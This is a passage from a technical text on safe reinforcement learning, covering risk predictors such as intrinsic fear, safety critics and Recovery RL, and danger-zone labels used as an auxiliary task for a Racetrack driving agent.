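3. Whenever the main network learns from a move to state s′ with reward r, its learning target is reduced by the fear score:

target = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero during training. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for approaching danger, several steps before any catastrophe.

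Lipton and colleagues call F a probability, but the equal sampling in step 2 distorts it. If only 2% of the states the agent visits are danger states, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true frequency of about 16%. The distortion matters little when λ rescales the score, but would matter if someone compared the score with a fixed limit on risk.

Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the penalty reduces the agent's average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With λ = 40, which they used in one of their toy problems, the same ε allows a loss of 0.8, so the guarantee is very weak. The result is useful only where good behaviour stays away from danger. That is doubtful in a race, because the fastest line through a bend passes close to a crash.

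That toy problem, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill where standing higher earns more reward but going too far means falling off. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent learned to stay on the hill, but later came to always move uphill and fell off. With intrinsic fear and k = 5, every agent stopped falling within 14 episodes. On three Atari games, the method earned more reward than ordinary deep Q-learning. It lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but about as many in *Seaquest*.

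The choice of k mattered. With k = 5 in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 in states that were only mildly dangerous. Lipton and colleagues concluded that fear seems not to help when it covers only states where a catastrophe is already inevitable, and they raised k to 20. They inspected individual runs rather than doing a controlled comparison, but their finding is direct evidence for warning early.

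### The safety critic

A fixed k requires the designer to know how early a warning must come. A safety critic avoids this by passing the risk backwards from one state to the one before it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a network Q_safe(s, a) to estimate the probability of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It learns from the equation

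Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a violation, and otherwise γ × the average of Q_safe(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there.

The corridor shows how the estimate builds up. Suppose the driver always brakes, the motor has a 10% chance of failing on each move, and there is no discount (γ = 1). At speed 1, right in front of the wall, the car crashes only if the motor fails, so the risk is 0.1. One step earlier, at speed 2 with 1 free cell, the motor may fail now or on the next move, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the calculation gives 0.27 for speed 3 with 3 free cells and 0.34 for speed 4 with 6. The critic arrives at the correct risk without a map or a list of possible manoeuvres.

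Here too, a discount below 1 can hide a distant crash. With γ = 0.9, a rule that rejects actions scored above 0.2 would allow an action that is certain to lead to a crash 16 steps later. The discount therefore has a similar effect to k, but it fades the warning out instead of cutting it off.

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic in a setting where failures do no harm, such as a simulator, and then use it while the agent learns a harder task. The agent samples several actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε. It then chooses among the rest in proportion to how likely the policy was to take them. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The training objective also includes a term that reduces how often the policy proposes risky actions.

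In simulated tests, a four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning the faster gait, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. In another test, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It took the detour when the designer set the threshold ε to 0.05, and the faster but riskier bridge when ε was 0.2.

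They also proved that the filtered policy stays below the threshold, but only under two strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and every state that has not yet failed must have an action that can lead to another state that has not failed. The second assumption does not hold in Racetrack, where a car at speed 2 directly in front of a wall crashes whatever it does.

### Why the estimate depends on the policy

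A safety critic averages over what the agent will do next, so its estimate depends on the agent's behavior as well as its current state. For example, suppose a car can be in an icy bend, parked or crashed. If the driver accelerates in the bend, the car crashes. If the driver brakes, the car stops safely half the time and otherwise slides on, still in the bend. A driver who always brakes never crashes, so the bend is fully recoverable.

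Let b be the probability that the driver brakes at each step and x the risk of being in the bend. The driver either accelerates and crashes, or brakes and has an even chance of facing the same risk again:

x = (1 − b) + b × x/2

Solving for x gives the second column of the table. The third column shows the critic's output for braking, x/2.

| How often the driver brakes | Risk in the bend | Estimated risk of braking now |
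|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the clumsy driver in the first row, even braking, the right action at the bend, appears to carry a 47% risk, because the critic's estimate assumes that the driver will accelerate at the next chance. The better driver in the third row has an 18% risk on the same ice.

Thomas and colleagues distinguish these two ideas by defining two functions. The first gives the probability of a violation under a given policy, and a safety critic estimates this function. The second gives the lowest probability that any policy can achieve, which is zero in the bend for every driver.

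With a threshold of 20%, a filter based on the clumsy driver's critic would reject both actions. The agent would then brake, because the rule is to take the least risky action. The car would eventually stop, and the new data would lower the estimate. But if the car could have turned off before the bend, the filter would have made it do so. Without new data, the 95% estimate could then persist long after the driver had learned to brake.

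Old data cause a related problem. If half the recorded decisions in the bend are to brake and half to accelerate, the critic learns a risk of 67%, which is far too high for the better driver. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that data from early, unsafe policies made their critic too pessimistic, so they trained it on recent episodes in which the critic's threshold already restricted the agent's actions. The intrinsic fear method instead keeps old data in a danger buffer, which protects against forgetting but also retains states that the agent has since learned to handle.

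### Conservative critics, recovery zones and contrastive learning

Later methods kept the idea of a learned risk but changed how the agent estimates or uses it. A network can underestimate the risk of actions that are rare in its training data. To counter this, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The estimate therefore rises most for actions that the policy favours but the agent has seldom tried.

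Their threshold also adapts to recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

Here χ is the failure rate per episode that the designer will accept, and V is the failure rate in the last round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and V = 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no action passes. The agent samples up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the least risky one.

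In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier safe-learning methods, with similar or better rewards. A lower χ reduced failures further but slowed learning. Some failures remained even with χ = 0, because the critic cannot predict danger until the agent has failed a few times.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) changed how the agent responds to a high risk estimate by giving it two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward, and the recovery policy only minimises the estimated risk. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The state-action pairs above the threshold form the recovery zone. The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so it gives a lower risk estimate to a state from which the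 recovery policy can usually avoid a violation.

The task policy must also learn what its proposals lead to. When the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, the agent records the outcome as though that proposal had caused it. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive at the wall leads to the agent being steered away from it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

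Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the agent recorded examples of violations, most of which they produced by steering it towards obstacles. For one task, in which a robot arm lifts a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, although the main experiments used 20,000. They scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to both counts, so even one violation can lower the score sharply. An agent with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no violations and 50 if it has one. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation and 3 times as high in tests on a real surgical robot.

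When a violation occurred, the critic had usually given a warning and the recovery policy had taken control but could not prevent the violation. A better predictor would have helped in these cases only by warning earlier.

Another difficulty is that an agent can observe that a state led to a crash, but it can never observe that a state is safe for good. A run that has not crashed yet may still do so. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid having to label anything as safe. Their classifier learns to tell state-action pairs from runs that ended in a violation apart from pairs drawn at random from all runs. If F is its output, Bayes' theorem gives

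risk = F / (1 − F)

The output cannot exceed 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 1. An output of 0.2 means a risk of 25%.

The method also offers a way to decide which steps in a failed run to blame. Intrinsic fear attributes the failure to the last k steps. Zhang and Guo count every step of a failed run as a positive example and estimate each state's risk by comparing failed runs with safe ones. If 30% of all runs crash, a start state that every run passes through gets a risk of 30%, while a state found only in failed runs gets 100%. These frequencies still depend on the policies that produced the runs.

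Zhang and Guo end a training run as soon as the risk exceeds a threshold η, and they subtract λ times the risk from every reward. They also work out how large λ must be, assuming that risk rises in a straight line from the start of a run to the crash. For a run of 100 steps with no risk at the start, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed 5.3 if η is 0.5 and 9.7 if η is 0.8. A higher threshold leaves fewer penalised steps before the crash, so the penalty for each must be larger. The straight-line assumption is a simplification, since in the corridor a single missed braking move can raise the risk from 34% to 100%. In four simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as that of Thomas and colleagues, without needing a model of the world.

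### "Potentially unsafe" states

Some tasks allow no violations at all, however rare. For these, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, defined a set of potentially unsafe states, which sounds like a set of states with some risk but is narrower. They build it backwards from the last step of an episode, H:

1. At step H, the set U_H contains the unsafe states.
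2. At step h, the set U_h contains everything in U_{h+1}, plus every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into U_{h+1}.

This is the earlier backward computation with its stricter rule for noise and a time limit. The set excludes a state that has one dangerous action and one perfectly safe action. It includes a state with a 1% risk under the best policy, which counts the same as a state where a violation is certain.

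In the earlier noisy corridor example, suppose a car has speed 4 and 10 free cells ahead. If the motor fails three times in a row, the car crashes on its third move, whatever the driver tried to do. The state is therefore potentially unsafe if at least three moves remain, but not if only two do. Throughout noisy Racetrack, the states that are potentially unsafe with n moves left are exactly those from which a coasting car crashes within n moves, because any action may fail and leave the car coasting, and the driver can always coast by choosing not to accelerate. Closheim's danger zone is based on the same count of moves.

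Xiong and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the set from experience. It starts by assuming that every action is safe. Whenever an action has an unexpected outcome, the algorithm records it and recomputes the sets. The total violation grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed term for the unexpected outcomes. They prove that no algorithm with good rewards can do fundamentally better in general. But the limit on the number of unexpected outcomes is S²AH, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a Racetrack map with 220,000 states and nine actions, S²A alone is over 400 billion, so the guarantee is informative only for much smaller problems.

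### Current predictors for walking robots and drones

The basic method from 2020 is still in use. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the near-term risk of each action, discards actions whose risk is above a limit, and picks the most valuable of the rest. A separate rule applies when every action is too risky. Other recent work has focused on the labels.

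*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) returned to a fixed horizon for a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. Each recorded state gets the label 1 if no fall follows within H steps and 0 otherwise. In training, a fall n steps away has weight 0.95ⁿ, since a distant fall is weaker evidence about the current state.

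Five networks make the prediction separately, and the method averages the most pessimistic 40% of their estimates. Because falls are rare, 80% of the training examples come from a buffer of unsafe states. As with intrinsic fear, this sampling means the output is not a true frequency. If the predicted safety drops too quickly, a shield shifts the robot's action slightly in the direction that most increases predicted safety. The policy also learns to propose actions that need little correction.

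Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it with noisy actions and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven terrain. It completed more episodes than it did with an ordinary policy or one with a shield that looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced rewards and sometimes the number of successful episodes.

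They also compared their critic with SafeFall, a 2025 system that predicts falls in humanoid robots and switches to a protective policy. SafeFall's predictor learns from runs divided into a safe early part, an ambiguous middle that gets no firm label, and an unsafe end. In this comparison, the unsafe part was the last 100 milliseconds, or five steps. The table shows the results when the robot was pushed. A missed alarm means the predictor called a dangerous case safe, and a false alarm means it called a safe case dangerous.

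| Terrain | Predictor | Missed alarms | False alarms | Average warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | receding-horizon critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| Uneven | receding-horizon critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. Ju and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile when a fall would have serious consequences. The results differ partly because the predictors have different purposes. SafeFall needs only enough warning to start a protective fall, while a shield needs enough time to prevent the fall altogether. The absolute figures should also be read with caution, because the reported accuracy of both predictors is between 55% and 62%, much lower than these error rates would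 imply if all the figures described the same predictions.

In *SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a drone searches a building for the place shown in a photograph, and a separate network estimates the probability of a collision from a depth image and the planned velocity. The researchers first trained this network on hard labels, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, but its predictions were poor because they did not rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle.

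Yan and colleagues therefore mixed in an equal share of soft labels based on distance:

soft label = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(β − d)))

Here d is the distance to the nearest visible obstacle, scaled between 0 and 1, and β is the chosen safety distance. The label is 0.5 at the safety distance, 0.73 when the drone is 0.1 closer and 0.27 when it is 0.1 further away. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system repeatedly adjusts the velocity in the direction that lowers the estimate. This requires a smooth slope, which hard labels alone did not provide.

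The soft labels don't depend on how the drone is moving. A drone hovering beside a wall gets the same soft label as one flying into it, so the network can learn the difference only from the hard labels. Half of the training signal therefore measures closeness rather than probability, which makes the method more like those that predict how far away failure is.

### The charge of excessive caution

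Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that such methods keep agents away from states they could learn to handle, and the experiments lend this objection some support. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested a robot hand that rotates a cube, the critic reduced drops, but an agent without it performed the task better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits slowed learning, and the 50-step horizon used by Ju and colleagues was too restrictive.

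Defenders reply that designers can adjust how cautious an agent is. In the bridge experiment, the same method produced both careful and bold agents, and a designer may reasonably want different settings for a toy robot and a surgical one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the safety limit slows convergence by only a bounded amount. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that much of the harm comes from making one policy pursue reward and safety at once, so they use a separate recovery policy, which leaves the task policy free to pursue reward. Yan and colleagues let their drone collide freely during training in simulation, because enforcing safety there would have hindered exploration in narrow rooms. They apply the collision predictor's corrections only in real flight.

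These replies work better when the threshold is too strict than when the estimate is wrong. In the icy bend example, raising the threshold to 50% would let the clumsy driver brake, but it would also allow the corridor car's real 34% risk of crashing. The better remedy is to update the critic as the driver improves, which requires the agent to keep visiting states it has learned to avoid, at least in a simulator.

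## The case for teaching both kinds of danger as side tasks

The two approaches described so far use a danger estimate to control the agent. They forbid risky actions, hand control to a recovery policy or subtract a penalty from the reward, so an error in the estimate can become an error in behaviour. Closheim's method does not override the agent's actions or change its rewards. The network learns to predict danger while it learns to drive, but the car never uses the predictions to choose an action, so they can help only through what the network learns in order to make them.

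Researchers call an extra prediction of this kind an auxiliary task, or side task. In theory, a side task has an advantage over a penalty because it doesn't change the reward, so the best policy stays the same. The penalty in intrinsic fear can make an overly cautious policy score better than the one that earns the most reward. A side task can also use a label for every step, including the many steps where the reward is zero.

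### How a side task trains the shared layers

The early layers of a neural network turn its input into features, such as whether the wall ahead is close for the car's speed. An output layer then turns the features into an answer. In an agent with a side task, both tasks use the same early layers, but each has its own output layer. Training lowers a combined loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are:

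total loss = main loss + λ × side-task loss

The weight λ sets how much the side task contributes to the total loss. Each update changes the shared layers to lower that total, so a side task with frequent labels can improve the features even when the main task offers little to learn from.

Closheim's main algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), shows why the main task may offer so little. Its network has an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the value V of a state. After k steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

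A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

This difference is the advantage. If it is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat its action, and the critic raises its estimate for the starting state. Closheim set k to 4. In Racetrack, if the episode doesn't end within those four steps, every reward in them is zero and A = 0.95⁴V(s₄) − V(s₀). The algorithm is then comparing two of the critic's estimates, which are both close to meaningless early in training. By contrast, a label such as "this car hits the wall in two moves if it coasts" is informative from the first episode.

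### UNREAL

Closheim started from UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built to play video games from screen images. They added three side tasks to an actor-critic algorithm:

- In pixel control, the network learns which actions would change each small region of the image the most.
- In reward prediction, it receives three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
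- In value replay, the critic trains again on recent experience from a replay buffer.

Reward prediction deals directly with sparse reward. The buffer holds the last 2,000 steps, and the method draws half of its training examples from those with a non-zero reward. If only one step in a hundred has a reward, such steps appear in training 50 times as often as they otherwise would. Similar resampling distorted the risk estimates of intrinsic fear, but Jaderberg and colleagues point out that here it doesn't bias the policy or the value function, because the reward predictor is used only to shape the features.

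On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same algorithm without side tasks. It matched the plain algorithm's best result with about a tenth of the experience. The side tasks used only the images, rewards and actions that the plain algorithm already had.

The experiments also showed that a side task can lower an agent's final score. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct its input image, the agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than the plain agent. They suspect that the network concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that bring a reward are rarely visible. They also had to choose the weight of each side task carefully. Reward prediction had a weight of 1, but pixel control had a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and even less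 on Atari games.

### Terminal prediction

A later side task comes closer to predicting danger. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to predict how close it was to the end of an episode. At step i, the target is

y = i / N

where N is the average length of the last 100 episodes. The target starts at 0 and reaches about 1 at the end. They first used the actual length of each episode for N, but then no label was available until the episode was over, and the task brought no significant improvement.

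They tried side-task weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on two Atari games. A weight of 1 made learning worse because the agent focused too much on the side task, and they settled on 0.5. With that weight, the agent did better on two of the other Atari games, on a simulated two-legged walker and in Pommerman, a bomb-throwing game that gives a reward only at the end. On the remaining games, it did about as well as without the side task. Each result comes from three training runs.

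In Racetrack, this target would be a poor measure of danger. If episodes last 20 steps on average, every car gets the target 0.5 on its tenth step, whether it is parked in the open or about to hit a wall. A target near 1 can precede a crash or a win. Kartal and colleagues suggest combining the prediction with the value estimate, since an episode about to end in a low-value state may have reached a dead end. Closheim's labels avoid both problems because they describe the state itself.

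### Side tasks do not help everywhere

Three years after UNREAL, *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) tested side tasks on 57 Atari games with a newer base agent. No side task improved on the plain agent on every game. Reward prediction never improved performance significantly, but it did not hurt performance either.

They also ran a stricter test in which only the side task could train the shared layers. On Atari, reward prediction and pixel control then led to almost no learning. Learning to drive and learning to predict crashes may likewise need different features, even if some overlap.

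Veeriah and colleagues trained a second network to pick prediction questions whose answers helped the main task. In the ten games where pixel control had helped the most, the learned questions brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

Later work has not produced a general method for choosing side tasks. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) reports that badly specified side tasks can slow learning significantly, and that what makes a good one is still unclear. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), the side task was to predict the network's own features one step ahead. The agent needed this task to learn in some environments, but the task was harmful in others. The suggested explanation is that it helps the critic retain information when the reward is uninformative. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement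 Learning* (2025) also lists sparse reward as a setting where side tasks can help.

Racetrack is such a setting, so it was reasonable to try a side task there. Pixel control could not be used because the agent receives fifteen numbers instead of an image. Closheim therefore looked for tasks that don't depend on images or a particular sensor, and built them from two facts that many environments can supply: whether the agent is still safe and whether it has reached the goal.

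### The two zones in temporal logic

Temporal logic combines such facts into statements about the future. Closheim calls the two facts *safe* and *goal*, and needs only four symbols for the definitions:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬ | not |
| ○ | in the next state |
| ∀ | on every possible path |
| ∃ | on at least one possible path |

Linear temporal logic has ¬ and ○ but describes a single path. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds ∀ and ∃, which allow statements about all the ways the future might branch. Closheim needed CTL to distinguish a certain crash, which happens on every path, from a possible crash, which happens on at least one.

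A state is in the unavoidable crash zone (UCZ) of degree 1 if it is still safe but every path leads to a crash on the next step:

UCZ 1 = ∀○¬safe

Each further ○ moves the statement one step into the future, so UCZ 3 is ∀○○○¬safe. The danger zone (DZ) has the same form with the other quantifier:

DZ 1 = ∃○¬safe

DZ 3 is accordingly ∃○○○¬safe. Strict CTL requires a quantifier before every ○, as in ∀○∀○∀○¬safe, but the shorter form means the same.

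A crash ends the episode, so the formulas work only if a crashed car counts as unsafe from then on. Under this rule, a car that is certain to crash on its next move also satisfies the formula for UCZ 3, so the degree of a state is the smallest number for which the formula holds.

CTL can also describe unavoidable-violation states without counting steps. The formula ∀(true U ¬safe), where U means "until", holds in a state if every path from that state eventually reaches an unsafe state. The unavoidable-violation states are the safe states that satisfy this formula.

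### From any bad action to repeated motor failure

Under the original definition of the danger zone, even a car parked directly in front of a wall is in DZ 1. Closheim was more interested in motor failures, and therefore kept only the path on which the motor fails at each step. With only one path left, no quantifier is necessary:

DZ n = ○ … ○ ¬safe, with n circles

The degree is now the number of the coasting move on which the car crashes. The motor never fails in the deterministic mode, but the labels are the same because they describe what would happen if it did.

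Closheim uses this simplified version in all the experiments. If a car is in DZ 5 and its motor fails, it is in DZ 4 on the next step. Any other action can move the car up or down by several degrees.

The zones overlap, but a state can have a different degree in each. The car at speed 4 with 5 free cells ahead crashes on its third move if it brakes and on its second if it coasts, so it is in UCZ 3 and DZ 2. The gap can be much larger. At speed 10 with 44 free cells ahead, the car is in UCZ 9 and DZ 5.

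When a crash is unavoidable, a car's DZ degree cannot be higher than its UCZ degree, because coasting is one of the car's options and cannot delay the crash longer than the best option. Every UCZ 1 state is also a DZ 1 state, because if every action leads to a crash on the next move, coasting does too. Closheim's labels rely on this fact.

### Computing the labels

To find the DZ degree, the program lets a copy of the car coast in the simulator and counts its moves until it crashes. The program returns −1 if the car is parked, because a parked car never crashes by coasting, and infinity if the car coasts over the goal line before it reaches a wall.

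The UCZ degree takes more work because the program has to rule out every escape. It searches the possible futures in layers:

1. Begin with a layer that contains only the current state.
2. Try all nine accelerations from every state in the layer.
3. If any resulting car stands still or has reached the goal, stop, because the original state is not in the UCZ.
4. Discard the cars that crashed and put the survivors in the next layer.
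5. If no car survived, return the number of layers searched. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the search reaches a chosen depth.

If some cars are still driving at that depth, the program treats the original state as outside the UCZ. The search ends as soon as it finds one escape, which saves a lot of time in states that are not dangerous.

For the car at speed 4 with 5 free cells, six of the nine accelerations push it into a side wall of the corridor immediately, and the other three lead to the second layer. Only the car that brakes again survives the second layer. It crashes in the third, and the program returns 3. With 6 free cells, the search would find a car that brakes to a stop on the fourth move.

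The pseudocode in the thesis differs from this description because it moves to the next layer after trying the actions of only one state. This doesn't matter at degree 1, where the first layer contains a single state.

Each state has nine successors, so the search covers up to 729 action sequences of three steps and about 387 million of nine. Closheim therefore allows for a depth limit, and the training labels use only degree 1.

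This restriction was not strictly necessary, because the backward computation described earlier finds every degree at once. On a map with 220,000 states, it would need to simulate each of the nine actions once per state, or about 2 million moves, before training began. The program could then have looked up the UCZ degree of any state the car visited.

### One number for each action

Closheim's side task has nine outputs, one for each acceleration. The label for an action describes the state in which the car would be after taking it, and combines both zones in a single number:

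- −1 if the car would be standing still
- 0 if it would be in UCZ 1
- its DZ degree in most other cases
- 99 if it would reach the goal by coasting

Closheim chose 99 to stand for infinity because it is far larger than any DZ degree on the maps. Merging the two zones loses no information at degree 1, since 0 means the car is in DZ 1 and cannot avoid the crash, while 1 means it is in DZ 1 but can still avoid it. The thesis does not specify a number for the actions that matter most, which are those that immediately crash the car or win the race.

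The following table applies the scheme to a car in the corridor. The cars are listed by their state after the action.

| Speed | Free cells ahead | Can the car stop if the motor works? | UCZ degree | DZ degree | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | yes | none | none | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | none | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | no | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | yes | none | 2 | 2 |
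| 10 | 44 | no | 9 | 5 | 5 |

### The network and its loss

The network receives the same fifteen numbers as Gros's agents. The car's position and velocity, together with the map, determine every label, so a network trained on one map can in principle learn the labels exactly. A new layout is harder because the eight wall distances describe only part of it.

Closheim modelled the network on Gros's, which has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The shared layers then have 5,184 adjustable weights. The side task adds an output layer with 585 more, the same as the actor's output layer, because both produce nine numbers from the same 64 features.

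At every step, the program stores the nine labels in a replay buffer with room for 2,000 steps. Each update draws a random batch of 64 and compares the predictions with the labels:

side-task loss = average over the batch of Σₐ (predictionₐ − labelₐ)²

The sum runs over the nine actions. Closheim trained one agent with only this side task and another that also used value replay. The complete loss for the second agent is

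L = L_actor + L_critic − λ_H H + L_replay + L_danger

Here H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all nine actions are equally likely. Subtracting it encourages the agent to keep exploring. Closheim tried four values for λ_H, from 0.005 to 0.04, and gave every other term a weight of 1. Most of the weights for the UNREAL tasks followed Jaderberg and colleagues. The danger task was new, so there was no earlier weight to follow, and Closheim tested only a weight of 1.

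### Doomed states with ordinary labels

The design's most serious weakness is that the network learns about only the last step before an unavoidable crash. A doomed car with more than one move left is labeled with its DZ degree, as if it could still avoid the crash. In the table, the cars at speed 4 with 5 and 6 free cells both have the label 2, although the first is certain to crash and the second can stop. The doomed car at speed 10 has a higher label than both, so it looks safer than either.

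The same thing can happen with two actions in one state. Suppose a car is at speed 4 with 8 free cells ahead. If it brakes, it will be at speed 3 with 5 free cells, and can still stop in time. If it holds its speed, it will be at speed 4 with 4 free cells, and can't. Both resulting cars crash on their second move if they coast, so both actions have the label 2. Accelerating has the label 0. Even a network that learned all three labels perfectly would not learn from them that holding speed makes a crash unavoidable and braking doesn't.

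In the corridor, the restriction makes the label least complete at high speed, where an early warning would be most valuable. A car at speed v is doomed if it has fewer than v(v − 1)/2 free cells, but it is in UCZ 1 only if it has fewer than v − 1. For speeds of 2 or more, the share of doomed positions that carry the label 0 is therefore 2/v, which is half at speed 4 and one in five at speed 10.

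Closheim also acknowledges this limit and suggests adding higher UCZ degrees so that the agent might recognise unavoidable crashes earlier. These degrees would need a separate output. The single number works only because UCZ 1 lies inside DZ 1, while a state in UCZ 3 can be in DZ 1, 2 or 3.

The DZ degree does not measure risk either. The car with 6 free cells is in DZ 2, and its motor has only a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, but its lowest achievable risk of a crash is 34% because a single failure is enough to cause one. At speed 4, cars with 8 and 10 free cells are both in DZ 3, but their risks are 21% and 5%. Repeated failure is only one way to crash, and when the car has little room, many others are more likely.

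The labels may still be useful even where they fail to separate cars that are certain to crash from cars that can still avoid it. To predict how long a car can coast, the network has to relate the car's speed to its distance from the wall, and a good driver needs that relation too. The side task may therefore produce features that help with driving. But better driving would not show that the network had learned which crashes are unavoidable.

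### Parked cars and goal-bound cars

On the label scale, a parked car ranks below one that is certain to crash on its next move. Closheim gave parked cars a low number because a car that stays parked never wins. The idea behind the danger zone is that a car should keep its degree high, so if parked cars had counted as infinitely safe, they would have looked the same as cars rolling towards the goal.

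However, the number combines two meanings. Values from 0 upwards describe how soon the car would crash, while −1 describes a lack of progress. Squared error treats them all as points on one line, so a parked car (−1) is 1 away from a car about to crash unavoidably (0), but 12 away from a car moving at speed 1 with 10 free cells ahead (11). To fit these labels, the network has to produce similar outputs for the safest and the most dangerous cars on the map.

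This order would be dangerous in a method that chose the action with the highest predicted label, because a car might choose a certain crash over standing still. Closheim's policy never uses the labels this way, so their order cannot directly cause a bad choice and can only affect the features in the shared layers.

The label 99 creates a larger imbalance, although Closheim considered it small enough not to distort the loss too much. If the network predicts 5 where the label is 99, the squared error is 94², or 8,836, as much as 8,836 predictions that are each wrong by 1. The effect on an update is less extreme because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, but the slope for this prediction is still as large as for 94 of the others combined. A network that trains on this loss will learn to recognise cars heading for the goal long before it learns to tell DZ 1 from DZ 2.

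Squared error also makes the network predict an average when it cannot tell cases apart. Suppose it cannot yet distinguish cars that will coast over the goal line from cars that will hit the wall beside it. If one in ten reaches the goal (target 99) and the others crash on their fifth move (target 5), the output with the lowest expected error is 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.4. The network would predict nearly three times the true degree for the nine in ten cars that crash.

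With equal weights, such errors can also dominate the main task. Before the agent first reaches the goal, the critic's targets mostly lie between −20 and 0, so a typical squared error is at most about 400. One missed 99 can add as much as 9,801, and a single state can have several. The imbalance shrinks once the agent starts winning, because the critic's targets then go up to 100. But the side task is supposed to help most before the first wins.

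Other designs avoid this problem by keeping the targets small. Kartal and colleagues scaled theirs to between 0 and 1, and still found that a weight of 1 was too high. *Drive-JEPA* (2026), an automated driving system, includes a side task that predicts the probability of a collision, also between 0 and 1, at each point of a planned route. In Racetrack, using the reciprocal of the DZ degree would also keep the targets small. A crash on the next coasting move would count as 1, a crash on the tenth as 0.1, and a car coasting to the goal as 0. Separate yes-or-no outputs could then indicate whether the car is parked or doomed.

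### Labels from the simulator

UNREAL's side tasks needed no additional information, so Jaderberg and colleagues could attribute its gains to better use of the same experience. Closheim's danger task requires extra information, which the program gets by querying the simulator. An agent that brakes never observes what would have happened if it had coasted, and it cannot tell from a single run that every alternative ends in a crash.

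The extra information is considerable. If each of the nine resulting cars coasts for five moves before it crashes, labelling one state takes 9 moves to produce the cars, 81 to check them for UCZ 1 and 45 to coast, for a total of 135 simulated moves per move the agent drives. Closheim gave all agents the same number of training episodes, but that count excludes the simulated moves.

The version of UNREAL that Closheim built for comparison learned only from the results of the actions it took, as did the plain actor-critic and deep Q-learning agents. Its replacement for pixel control predicts the fifteen input numbers that would follow each of the nine actions, which makes 135 outputs. The agent observes the result of only one action at each step, so it can train only 15 of those outputs. The danger task can train all nine of its outputs at every step.

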